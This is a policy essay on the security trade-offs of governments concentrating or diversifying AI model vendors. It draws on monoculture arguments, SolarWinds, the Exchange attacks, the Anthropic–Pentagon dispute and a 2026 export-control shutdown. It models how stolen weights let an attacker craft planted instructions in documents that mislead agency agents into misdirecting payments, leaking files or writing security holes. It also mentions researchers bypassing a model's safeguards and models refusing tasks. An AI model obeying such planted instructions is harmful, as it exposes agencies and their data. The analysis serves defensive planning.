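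### The 2003 argument about Microsoft

Security researchers made a similar argument about Windows in 2003. By one count, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States the year before. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that this dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time, and that the only solution was to end the monoculture. Its publisher was a trade association that had warned of the dangers of software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, though the association described the paper's conclusions as independent.

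Geer and colleagues mainly feared what they called cascade failure. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and the Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because the next computer was likely to be similar to the last. Spare computers protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but a spare with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same worm. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended using different kinds of system, as a farmer plants more than one crop. They blamed Microsoft for making this difficult, arguing that it had tied its applications so closely to Windows that customers struggled to leave, and that the resulting complexity produced more flaws.

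Sharing a model concentrates risk. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing any given model in a year, and ten agencies use AI. If all ten share one model, there is a 10% chance that a theft exposes all of them. If each has its own model and the thefts are independent, the chance that all ten are exposed is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The average number of exposed agencies is one in both cases. Sharing therefore replaces frequent small losses with a rare large one, which a government may find much harder to survive. The calculation assumes that the shared model is no better guarded than the ten separate ones, which supporters of a single platform dispute.

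Sharing a model also makes its weights more worth stealing. RAND observed that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because they can use each discovery in many operations. By the same reasoning, an intelligence service that wouldn't spend years trying to steal one agency's model might do so for a model that dozens of agencies run.

Geer and colleagues wanted governments to limit any operating system to 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interface specifications and offer its Office programs on rival systems, so that customers could switch. GenAI.mil would have broken the 50% limit until the end of August 2026, when it got its second and third vendors.

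A limit on any one product's share works better against worms than against someone with a stolen model. Each infected computer tries to infect others, so halving the share of vulnerable computers roughly halves the number that each one infects. If that number falls below one, the outbreak dies out. A thief chooses targets deliberately, so if half of all agencies run the stolen model, that half remains exposed whatever the others use. An attack could conceivably spread between models too, because one office's model may write a document that another's reads, and a planted instruction could travel with it. The comparison with Windows becomes closer as agencies connect more of their agents to one another.

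Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake because of the report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Critics, including an analyst in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, replied that any popular system attracts attackers. In 2006, however, Microsoft announced that it would make Windows Vista more resistant to viruses and worms by scrambling parts of its code, which offered some diversity within a single product.

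More recently, *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) applied the idea of monoculture to AI models in government. The essay is mostly about shared errors, such as several models misreading the same military drills as preparation for war. Such errors could occur without any theft of model weights, which the essay doesn't consider.

### SolarWinds, step by step

The best-known case of one supplier exposing many agencies is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The account in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the US government's audit office, runs as follows:

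1. Intruders entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.
2. They first inserted test code into Orion.
3. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that later went into Orion's updates.
4. From late March to early June 2020, SolarWinds offered those updates to customers without realizing that they contained a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system.
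5. On a customer's system, the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks. It then collected information, and in some cases contacted the intruders' servers.
6. The intruders reviewed what they had collected and decided which customers to pursue. They used the backdoor to install more malicious software on those customers' systems.
7. A private security firm found the first evidence in November 2020, and made it public in December.

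The intruders were therefore active for about 22 months before anyone outside discovered them, and the first altered updates had been available for more than seven months. The Washington Times (2021) reported that federal cybersecurity officials did not know about the operation until the private firm found it.

The number of SolarWinds victims depends on whether one counts every customer that may have installed the backdoor or only those the intruders broke into. SolarWinds told regulators that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 may have installed an altered version, according to Krebs on Security (2020). The company later estimated that the intruders had broken into fewer than 100 of them. The White House count, in a timeline by ChannelE2E, was slightly higher, at nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. By either count, the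 intruders broke into fewer than 1% of the customers that may have installed the backdoor.

### How far the comparison holds

SolarWinds shows that a hostile state will spend years on a supplier to reach its customers. It also suggests qualifying the claim that one theft exposes many agencies "at once". Nearly 18,000 organizations were exposed at about the same time, but the intruders concentrated on customers with high intelligence value. Breaking into each one took work and increased the risk of discovery. Someone with a stolen model would probably be selective for the same reasons, since any planted document might reveal the operation. The work might be less of an obstacle than in 2020, because the stolen model could help write a suitable document for each target.

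SolarWinds delivered the malicious code to its own customers, which gave the intruders direct entry to those customers' systems, whereas stolen weights give a thief only knowledge of the model. The thief still has to get a document to each agency, have the model read it, and hope that the model's permissions allow something useful. A closer AI equivalent of SolarWinds would be an intruder secretly changing the weights before the developer sent them out. That would take much the same access as stealing them, but the developer could detect the change by comparing the file with a trusted original.

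The Microsoft Exchange attacks of 2021, which GAO describes in the same report, are a better match for weight theft. Exchange is email and calendar software that many organizations ran on their own servers. Hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security knew of flaws in it that Microsoft did not, and were using them as early as January. Microsoft disclosed the flaws in March and estimated that about 400,000 customers were at risk. The hackers exploited the flaws by sending suitable input to one server after another, without tampering with the product itself. A thief with a stolen model would similarly use private knowledge of its weaknesses to attack the systems that run it. But the Exchange flaws gave reliable control of a server, while a planted document gives the attacker only a chance of influencing a model, which may have little power to act.

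AI's greatest disadvantage compared with software such as Exchange is that its flaws are harder to repair. Microsoft could fix a flaw in Exchange by correcting particular lines of code, and every customer who installed the patch was rid of that flaw. A model has no equivalent lines to correct, because each weight contributes to a vast number of replies. Training the model on examples of an attack can greatly reduce the attack's success rate, but variations that the developer hasn't thought of may still work, and a thief can prepare them in private. Filters and tighter permissions also help, but they guard against the model's weaknesses without removing them.

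Fixes are easier to distribute for AI than for conventional software. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, a patch for the flaw was already six months old, but many users had not installed it. A vendor that hosts a model can replace it for all its customers within days if it knows about the theft. But replacing the model would not undo the damage done before then. In the Exchange attacks, the hackers left behind small programs that let them back in after Microsoft had fixed the original flaws. Similarly, if a misled programming agent had written a security hole into an agency's software, the hole would remain after the agency switched models.

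## The case for one well-defended platform

Supporters of concentration argue that a shared model can be better guarded than the separate models it replaces, a possibility that the arithmetic against sharing leaves out. Much security work costs about the same whether a system has a thousand users or a million, so a government that relies on one system can afford to guard it better than it could guard five. Its best specialists can all learn that system and fix each flaw once for everyone. Staff have only one tool to learn, and a small agency gets the same strong model as a large one.

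Security researchers made most of the case for one well-defended platform in replies to the 2003 paper on Microsoft. They were writing about operating systems, and some of their points apply better than others to AI models.

### Guarding one basket

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later qualified its argument. In 2006, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* quoted him as saying that the danger had grown. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monocultures dangerous but found basic flaws in the argument against them.

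The argument understated the cost of diversity, for example. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs experts in both. Some knowledge carries over, so the cost doesn't double. Schneier still favored using one system and guarding it closely, because he thought one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by people who knew them less well.

Testers who check AI models against planted instructions have to repeat the work for every model and every release. If three vendors each release four models a year, they have to run twelve rounds of tests. With one vendor they run four, and can spend three times as long on each.

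Schneier also doubted that a few products provide much diversity, and considered two "little better than one". South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company might buy routers from three vendors. Governments that want frontier AI models can choose among only a handful of developers.

A second product may even make matters worse, because an attacker can look for the weaker of the two. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) argues that diversity reduces the risk of one catastrophic failure but adds places where something can fail. The added risk depends on what each product can access. If two assistants can both open an agency's contract files, an attacker needs to mislead only the weaker one, whereas if they serve different agencies, the weaker one exposes only its own agency's files.

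### Which attacks diversity stops

Diversity works best against an attack that relies on one product's flaw and spreads by itself. A worm written for Windows stops when it reaches a Linux computer. It won't infect every Windows computer either. Schneier pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still had different firewalls, settings and updates. Agencies that share a model also use different instructions and filters with it. But these differences protect less against a spy, who may care about only a few offices and can test attacks on a stolen copy of the model using likely settings.

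Using different products gives little protection against an attack on something they all share. Schneier's examples were common standards such as PDF, which every computer needs to exchange files. Language models share a basic weakness because they all read instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Switching vendors doesn't remove this weakness, though the wording that exploits it may differ between models.

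Using a variety of platforms also doesn't make people more careful. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* argued that the Morris worm of 1988 exploited several flaws, and that the real monoculture was one of careless programmers, administrators and users. It suggested that adding more platforms would probably make their mistakes more common. An office that lets an agent send email without approval can't fix that mistake by changing models, and an office with three kinds of agent has three sets of permissions to get right.

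### Variation within one product

A government might be able to use one product without running identical copies of it. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, considered how attackers would react to different defenses. They concluded that the usual warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense. Schneider and Lala (2009) likewise argued that automatic variation makes it hard for one piece of malware to do widespread damage.

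Automated diversity uses software to make each copy of a program slightly different without changing what it does, so defenders still have only one product to learn and patch. For example, many attacks work only if the attacker knows where a piece of code sits in memory. If the system picks a new location at random each time the program starts, an attack that worked on one computer will probably crash the program on the next.

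Making copies differ so that one attack won't work on all of them is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. A vendor could give each agency's copy different standing instructions or a little extra training. In the *Antares-Smaug* experiments, ordinary further training cut the success of existing attacks by about half. That is useful, but randomizing memory locations in ordinary software can reduce an attacker's odds to one in thousands or worse. An attacker with the model's original weights could also make dozens of retrained copies and keep only the attacks that work on most of them.

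Training on examples of attacks did much better in the same experiments. This also favors concentration, because finding good examples takes skilled work, and a vendor that has done that work once can give the hardened model to every agency.

### The move to GenAI.mil

The military's recent experience gives some support for concentrating at least the platform. The Air Force Research Laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024. It had 700,000 users before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. But in April 2025 the Army blocked it from Army networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, told the magazine that the Army wanted "guardrails in place" before using AI on real work. The two services had reached opposite conclusions about whether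 the same chatbot was safe enough, and each had to do its own checking.

GenAI.mil gave the military services a common platform. Weeks after GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force shut down NIPRGPT months ahead of schedule. A memo obtained by DefenseScoop told users to move their work and data to GenAI.mil or another approved system. MeriTalk reported that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink explained the change as "simplifying our capabilities". *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) reports that all five of the Pentagon's military services had adopted GenAI.mil by February 2026.

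The consolidation was incomplete. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reports that the Army kept CamoGPT, its own tool built around Army doctrine and training materials, as a research platform. The Army also runs a separate workspace with more than 23 approved commercial models. The Marine Corps was dropping its older tools, while the Coast Guard was still improving one, Ask Hamilton.

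GenAI.mil stopped being a single-model platform in August 2026, when it added ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent described the aim as letting staff use each company's "distinct technical strengths", and a Pentagon official spoke of preventing dependence on one vendor. This weakens the claim that concentration gives everyone the strongest model, because different models may be strongest for different tasks, and the ranking can change with the next release.

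A shared portal can provide many of the benefits that supporters of concentration describe. It has one login system, one set of activity records and one place to cut off a misbehaving agent, whichever models it offers. Its administrators still have to test each model, and staff have to learn how the models differ. No portal would stop a thief from copying a model's weights at the developer's data center.

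### One buyer, several sellers

The GSA's OneGov program concentrates purchasing rather than models. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title is short for "super intelligence", had these offers in late November 2026:

| Product | Price | Ends | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 | All levels of government |
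| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal only |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal only |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal only |

Five vendors may provide fewer than five different models. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes Perplexity's product as supporting "multiple leading AI models", so an agency that already uses ChatGPT or Claude may get the same model through Perplexity.

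The low-priced introductory offers had limits. The $1 offer for ChatGPT included unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for only 60 days. The original deal for Claude covered both its business and government editions (GSA, 2025), but the government edition lacks the programming agent Claude Code. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) lists no programming tools. An agency that buys one elsewhere may have to negotiate its own terms for the kind of AI that could leave lasting flaws in government software.

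The offers also left future prices vague. FedScoop found that Google's reseller told agencies they would have to renew at a price per user, while Anthropic's gave no renewal terms. The newer deals for ChatGPT and Claude charge by how much text they process. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

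### Security apart from cost and convenience

Officials often promote these purchases as cheaper, easier and safer. The GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, but a discount doesn't protect a model's weights, and nothing requires agencies to spend the savings on security. The discounts could also create a security problem later. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argues that agencies lose their bargaining power once they depend on a product, and they would need that power to demand better protection.

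Joint buying has one security advantage. Laura Stanton, who then ran the GSA's purchasing arm, argued that agencies that buy separately get different terms and have less leverage. OneGov promises common terms on support, patching and access controls. It also covers supply-chain risks, of which the GSA cites counterfeit products, unauthorized resellers and prohibited sources. Those risks all concern what an agency receives, unlike the theft of a model's weights, which leaves the agency's copy working normally.

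Convenience affects security too, because people work around tools they dislike. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals admitted to using AI tools their organization had not approved. A good approved assistant should reduce that share and the amount of government data going to unvetted services, but several good models on one portal might do so just as well.

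### The break-even condition

The main objection is that a better-defended target is also more valuable. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, called the extra risk of a popular product its "monoculture penalty". Part of that penalty is that infections spread faster, which matters little here. The other part is that popular products attract more attackers, which applies fully to a model that a whole government uses.

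Concentration can still be worth it if the defenses improve enough. Suppose that a government uses several models and expects p thefts of their weights a year, each causing harm L on average. If it moved everyone to one model, it would expect q thefts a year, each causing h times as much harm. Concentration reduces the expected harm if

q × hL < p × L, or equivalently p / q > h.

In words, if concentration makes a theft four times as harmful, it must make theft more than four times as rare.

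That is easier than it sounds, because p counts thefts from all the vendors. Take four vendors that each serve a quarter of the government and each have a 5% chance of a theft in a given year, so that p is 0.2. If harm simply grows with the number of agencies exposed, h is 4, and the single model breaks even at 0.2 / 4, or 5%. It only has to be slightly better guarded than each of the four was. Other assumptions change the answer:

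| What a theft exposes | h | The single model's yearly chance of theft must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stolen model's users | 4 | 5% |
| Only the stolen model's users, but losing all agencies at once is especially damaging | 10 | 2% |
| The stolen model's users and those of one other model | 2 | 10% |
| Every model's users | 1 | 20% |

Attack transfer therefore strengthens the case for concentration. If attacks built on any one of the four models work on all of them, using four vendors gives a thief four places to steal a model from and doesn't protect any vendor's users from the resulting attacks.

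The 2% row is the one that should worry a government. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) argues that monoculture risk is manageable for most systems but a national security risk in government ones. A business that loses its office software for a week can catch up later. But if a foreign power misled many agencies during a crisis, the harm could far exceed the sum of the separate failures, because agencies rely on one another for help and information.

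The single model would need even stronger defenses because a bigger target attracts more attacks. Suppose that each of the four vendors faces one serious attempt a year, with a 5% chance of success. If all four attempts were aimed at the single model instead, each would need a chance of success below 1.25% to keep the yearly total under 5%. The defenses would therefore have to be four times as good, and better still if the bigger target drew new attackers.

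Choosing a single vendor wouldn't automatically produce that improvement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have commercial reasons to guard their weights whether or not the government is a customer, and dropping two of them wouldn't move their security teams to the third. The savings Schneier described apply to the government's own work, such as monitoring and testing. To make theft less likely, the government would have to use its buying power to demand stronger protection everywhere the developer keeps the weights, perhaps moving from RAND's level 3 to level 4. This is the strongest argument for concentration, but it depends on a contract requirement that goes beyond the published OneGov terms on patching and access.

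### Why nobody can measure either figure

The record of known thefts is too short to estimate the yearly chance of one. Suppose five leading developers had each gone three years without a theft. Even if the true chance were 18% a year for each company, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in those 15 company-years. The record therefore can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one, and that difference decides the question. Some thefts may also have gone undetected. RAND's levels don't help with the estimate, because they describe which attackers a defense should stop, not how often those attackers will try.

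The harm multiplier, h, is uncertain for other reasons. It depends on how many agencies run the same weights, what their models can do without approval, and how often attacks carry over to other vendors' models. Agencies and vendors have published little about any of these. It also depends on how quickly the developer notices a theft and replaces the model.

A government could at least estimate h by experiment. It could give its own testers a copy of the weights for three months, have them send planted documents to offices that had agreed to take part, and count how many got through. Repeating the exercise with the offices split among several vendors would show how much the extra models helped.

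## The case for buying from several vendors

The Pentagon relied on one vendor's model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in September 2026 that one of the department's mistakes was that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", Vincent reported. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court, but Michael considered the reliance a mistake regardless of the dispute. Any single vendor might fall behind its rivals and leave troops with a worse tool.

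Buying from several vendors protects a government if one of them falls behind, quarrels with it or has to withdraw its product. Protecting against theft this way is harder, and some ways of using several vendors make theft more dangerous.

### The break with Anthropic

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. It reached classified networks through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, as Vincent reported in October 2026. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

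The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized both sides' positions. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The Pentagon argued that no vendor should have a veto over lawful operations. Michael also claimed that Anthropic expected the department to call the company for permission in real time when it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court noted that Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

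On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Secretary Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on national security systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

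### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

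On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the ruling would threaten all defense contractors, Vincent reported.

The majority's fear of a shutdown is hard to reconcile with the evidence in the California case. Neither side there disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had such access and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, which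 could look like a shutdown to the user. The Pentagon could find many such refusals in the tests it runs before approving a model.

Anthropic could have stopped supplying new models, but it couldn't have immediately cut the Pentagon off. The copies on classified networks kept working, and the Pentagon lost them because its own leaders decided to remove them.

### Days for a chatbot, months for Maven

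Civilian offices dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's AI. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This instruction would have been more useful before the ban.

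The military took much longer because Claude was built into working systems such as Maven. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. But in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

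On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10 Michael said the classified migration was about 90% complete. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would be done by the end of the month.

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology. But two of the news reports they relied on date from March. Michael had more recent information, though he also had a reason to make the change look easy. He claimed that Maven's users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. But according to a news report carried by WDEZ after the blacklisting, many in the federal government considered Anthropic's models more capable than their rivals.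 Most of the classified work had probably moved by October, but it's uncertain whether the last tenth had.

Replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven also left the Pentagon still dependent on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

### The June 2026 shutdown

A second cutoff affected the public as well. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes an order that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent to Anthropic on June 12. The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models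 off for everyone.

The order followed work by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Commerce withdrew the order almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time and agreed to give the government access to new models before release. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls and didn't define when it would.

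Government users who relied on either model through an ordinary cloud service probably lost access. Spencer Fane describes the shutdown as total and mentions no exception for agencies, but it names none that lost access. The number of agencies affected may have been small, because the February order had already pushed many off Claude. NASA and the National Security Agency may have been among them, since both had reportedly started using Mythos in April. Anthropic could not switch off copies of its models on the Pentagon's own systems.

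Customers got no warning, because Commerce dealt only with Anthropic. Spencer Fane advises customers to arrange a tested failover (a rehearsed switch to another vendor's model) and to make sure their contracts allow it. A second vendor would have helped in June because the order named only one company's models. It would not help if the government restricted every frontier model at once. That summer OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at first, after a government request, so simultaneous restrictions on two vendors are plausible.

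Both cases involved a loss of supply rather than stolen weights. They are good evidence that a government needs a second vendor when a model becomes unavailable, but they don't show that a second vendor helps when someone secretly copies a model.

### Three vendors and a thief

Suppose a government buys from three vendors, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each vendor's model in a given year. Assume for now that the thefts are independent and that an attack built on one model fails on the others. An agency is exposed if a thief can use stolen weights to attack it.

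If the government divides its agencies equally among the vendors, each agency still has a 5% chance of exposure, so the expected share of agencies exposed is 5%, the same as with one vendor. The chance that at least one vendor loses its model is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that all three do is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Compared with using a single vendor, the government is almost three times as likely to have some agencies exposed, but 400 times less likely to have all of them exposed.

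If every agency uses all three models, and each model can read the same files and take the same actions, a thief needs to steal only one of them. Each agency's chance of exposure rises to 14.3%, nearly three times the chance with one vendor. The agencies would also all be exposed together, because they all use the stolen model.

The three models could instead check each other, so that an attack works only if it misleads at least two. A thief would then need to steal two models. The chance that at least two are stolen is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%.

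| Arrangement | Expected share of agencies exposed | Chance that some are exposed | Chance that all are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor for everyone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three vendors, agencies divided among them | 5% | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Every agency uses all three | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Every agency uses three models that check each other | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.73% |

An agency's yearly risk depends more on how the vendors are arranged than on how many there are. The government has three vendors in each of the last three rows, but the risk ranges from 0.73% to 14.3%.

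Letting staff choose from a menu of models, as GenAI.mil does, can leave them almost as exposed to a stolen model as using all three would. Suppose a thief has one of the three models, and staff open each document in a model picked at random. One planted document has a one-in-three chance of reaching the stolen model. If the thief sends ten, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%.

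Both assumptions behind these figures could be wrong. Only experiments can show whether different vendors' models have different weaknesses. The thefts may not be independent, because the vendors share suppliers. Eyre points out in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. A break-in at one of them could give an attacker access to more than one developer's weights.

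Even a small shared risk makes a large difference. If there is also a 1% yearly chance that a single operation steals all three models, the chance of total exposure with the agencies divided among vendors rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, roughly an 80-fold increase. With models that check each other, the risk rises from 0.73% to about 1.7%. A government that wants the full benefit of several vendors would therefore have to consider where each one keeps its weights, as well as which companies it buys from.

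### How models could check each other

An office that pays invoices could have three models from different vendors each read an invoice and report the amount and the bank account. Ordinary software would compare the answers and make the payment only if at least two agreed. If a planted instruction made the stolen model report the thief's account, the matching answers from the other two would override it.

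The models have to work separately for this to succeed. If the second model only reviews the first one's summary, it can't see what the summary left out. The summary might also carry the planted instruction and mislead the second model too.

Voting among three models works well for short answers that software can compare, such as an amount, a date or a yes or no, but poorly for reports, because three good summaries of the same document will differ. It also triples the processing, so an agency might reserve it for payments, access rights and software changes.

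The 0.73% figure applies to actions that need two votes, but not to leaks of secrets. All three models read the invoice and its accompanying files. If each can also visit web addresses, a thief who misleads any one of them can make it send the files out before the vote. The risk of a leak is therefore still 14.3%. The agency can prevent this by blocking all three models from outside connections and letting only the comparing software act.

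Most office work doesn't need three models at once. An agency can use one vendor's model every day and keep another's on standby, with no access to the agency's files until it's needed. A thief can't attack the agency through a standby model that reads none of its files, so the agency's risk stays at 5%. The agency can also switch to the standby if the main vendor withdraws its model or discovers that someone has stolen it. This works only if the other vendors have spare capacity. If three vendors each serve a third of the government and one drops out, the load on each of the other two rises by half.

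### What extra vendors cost

The government has to check each vendor's staff, subcontractors and data centers, and test each product. The Pentagon spent months on security testing before it added OpenAI's product to GenAI.mil, according to Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. New releases need tests too. Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model, it and the cloud companies gave the model realistic prompts and compared its replies with baselines and with people's answers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A standby model needs the same work even though nobody is using it, and if an agency skips a few releases, its standby may not be ready.

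Documents move easily from one vendor to another. Standing instructions are also easy to copy because they are only text, but wording that works well with one model may work less well with another. Staff may have to rebuild agents they made with one vendor's tools, such as the many that Pentagon staff built with Google's Agent Designer.

Further training can't be transferred from one company's model to another's. The changes it makes to the first model's weights are useless in the second, whose weights are different numbers in a different arrangement. To switch models, the agency would have to keep its training examples and pay for the training again.

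Connections to other software add to the work of changing vendors. In September 2026 an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other programs send requests to a model. Without one, the platform is less useful but easier to leave, because there are fewer connections to rebuild. Agencies that want a platform that is both useful and easy to leave could route every request through their own software, so that changing vendors means changing one connection. That software would be a shared component that also needs protection.

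In return for these costs, an agency gains some bargaining power, because it can credibly threaten to switch to an alternative it has already tested. Supporters of a single platform argue that one big customer could demand better protection for the model weights, but a vendor has less reason to agree if it knows the customer would need more than six months to leave.

The Pentagon has made it harder for itself to buy from several vendors. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum requires contracts for AI services to allow any lawful use, which excludes vendors that insist on other limits and shrinks an already short list.

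### The rules against lock-in

A customer is locked in when it stays with a worse or riskier product because leaving the vendor would cost too much. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22. The memorandum directs agencies planning to buy AI to consider how easily they could move their data and whether the product will work with other products in the long term. Their contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as transfer of knowledge to the agency, portability of data and models, and transparent pricing.

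Before the memorandum, draft OMB guidance under President Biden had urged agencies to keep enough rights to their data to avoid lock-in, and to promote products that work together. Eyre proposed stronger terms, under which agencies could be required to use more than one cloud provider and contracts could ban egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out.

Commercial frontier models are portable only in a limited sense, because their developers don't hand over the weights. If they did, each transfer would create another copy that could be stolen. An agency that changes vendors can realistically take its data, instructions, training examples and test questions. The test questions may be the most valuable, because they let the agency check quickly whether a new vendor's model can do the job.

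M-25-22 addresses the difficulty of leaving a vendor, so an agency could follow it and still connect three models to the same files. It also excludes national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of military forces. The Pentagon's hardest migration, replacing Claude in Maven, was in that category, so the memorandum would not have required the Pentagon to plan for it.

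## The case for open-weight models run by the government itself

An agency that leaves a commercial vendor can't take the model with it, because the vendor keeps the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agency can run a copy on its own computers for as long as it likes.

Supporters also argue that a government using a model with public weights can't be harmed by their secret theft. A government that uses a closed model depends on the developer to keep the weights secret, and it may never learn that the developer has failed. If the weights are already public, the government's defenses have to work from the start against an enemy who has studied the model.

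### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument is based on a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher system should stay safe even if it fell into enemy hands, because an army has to teach its system to many people and the enemy will eventually capture or bribe one of them.

Modern ciphers follow this rule by separating the method from the key. Encrypting a message m with a method E and a key k produces the scrambled text c = E(k, m). Only k needs to be secret. It is a random number, often 128 bits long, so an attacker who knows everything else still faces 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible keys. If someone steals k, the users can pick a new one almost instantly and keep the same method. Publishing E also lets experts everywhere look for flaws, and people come to trust a cipher when those experts keep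 failing to break it.

A language model's reply depends on its weights, W, and the text it reads, x. Publishing W is like publishing E, because anyone can then look for flaws. But a model has no equivalent of k, a small secret that keeps it safe when the attacker knows everything else. The possible substitutes are much weaker:

- **Secret standing instructions.** An attacker can guess at their wording, and users can sometimes coax a model into repeating them.
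- **A code word.** The agency could put a secret word in front of its genuine instructions and tell the model to ignore any others. But the model reads this rule as more text, and the right wording in a planted document may still overcome it. With a cipher, the wrong key produces gibberish every time.
- **Private further training.** This changes W, but many of the original model's weaknesses can survive it.

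Public testing is also less reassuring for language models than for ciphers. A good cipher can stay in use for decades while experts try to break it. Testers of language models usually find successful attacks, and a new version replaces the model within months.

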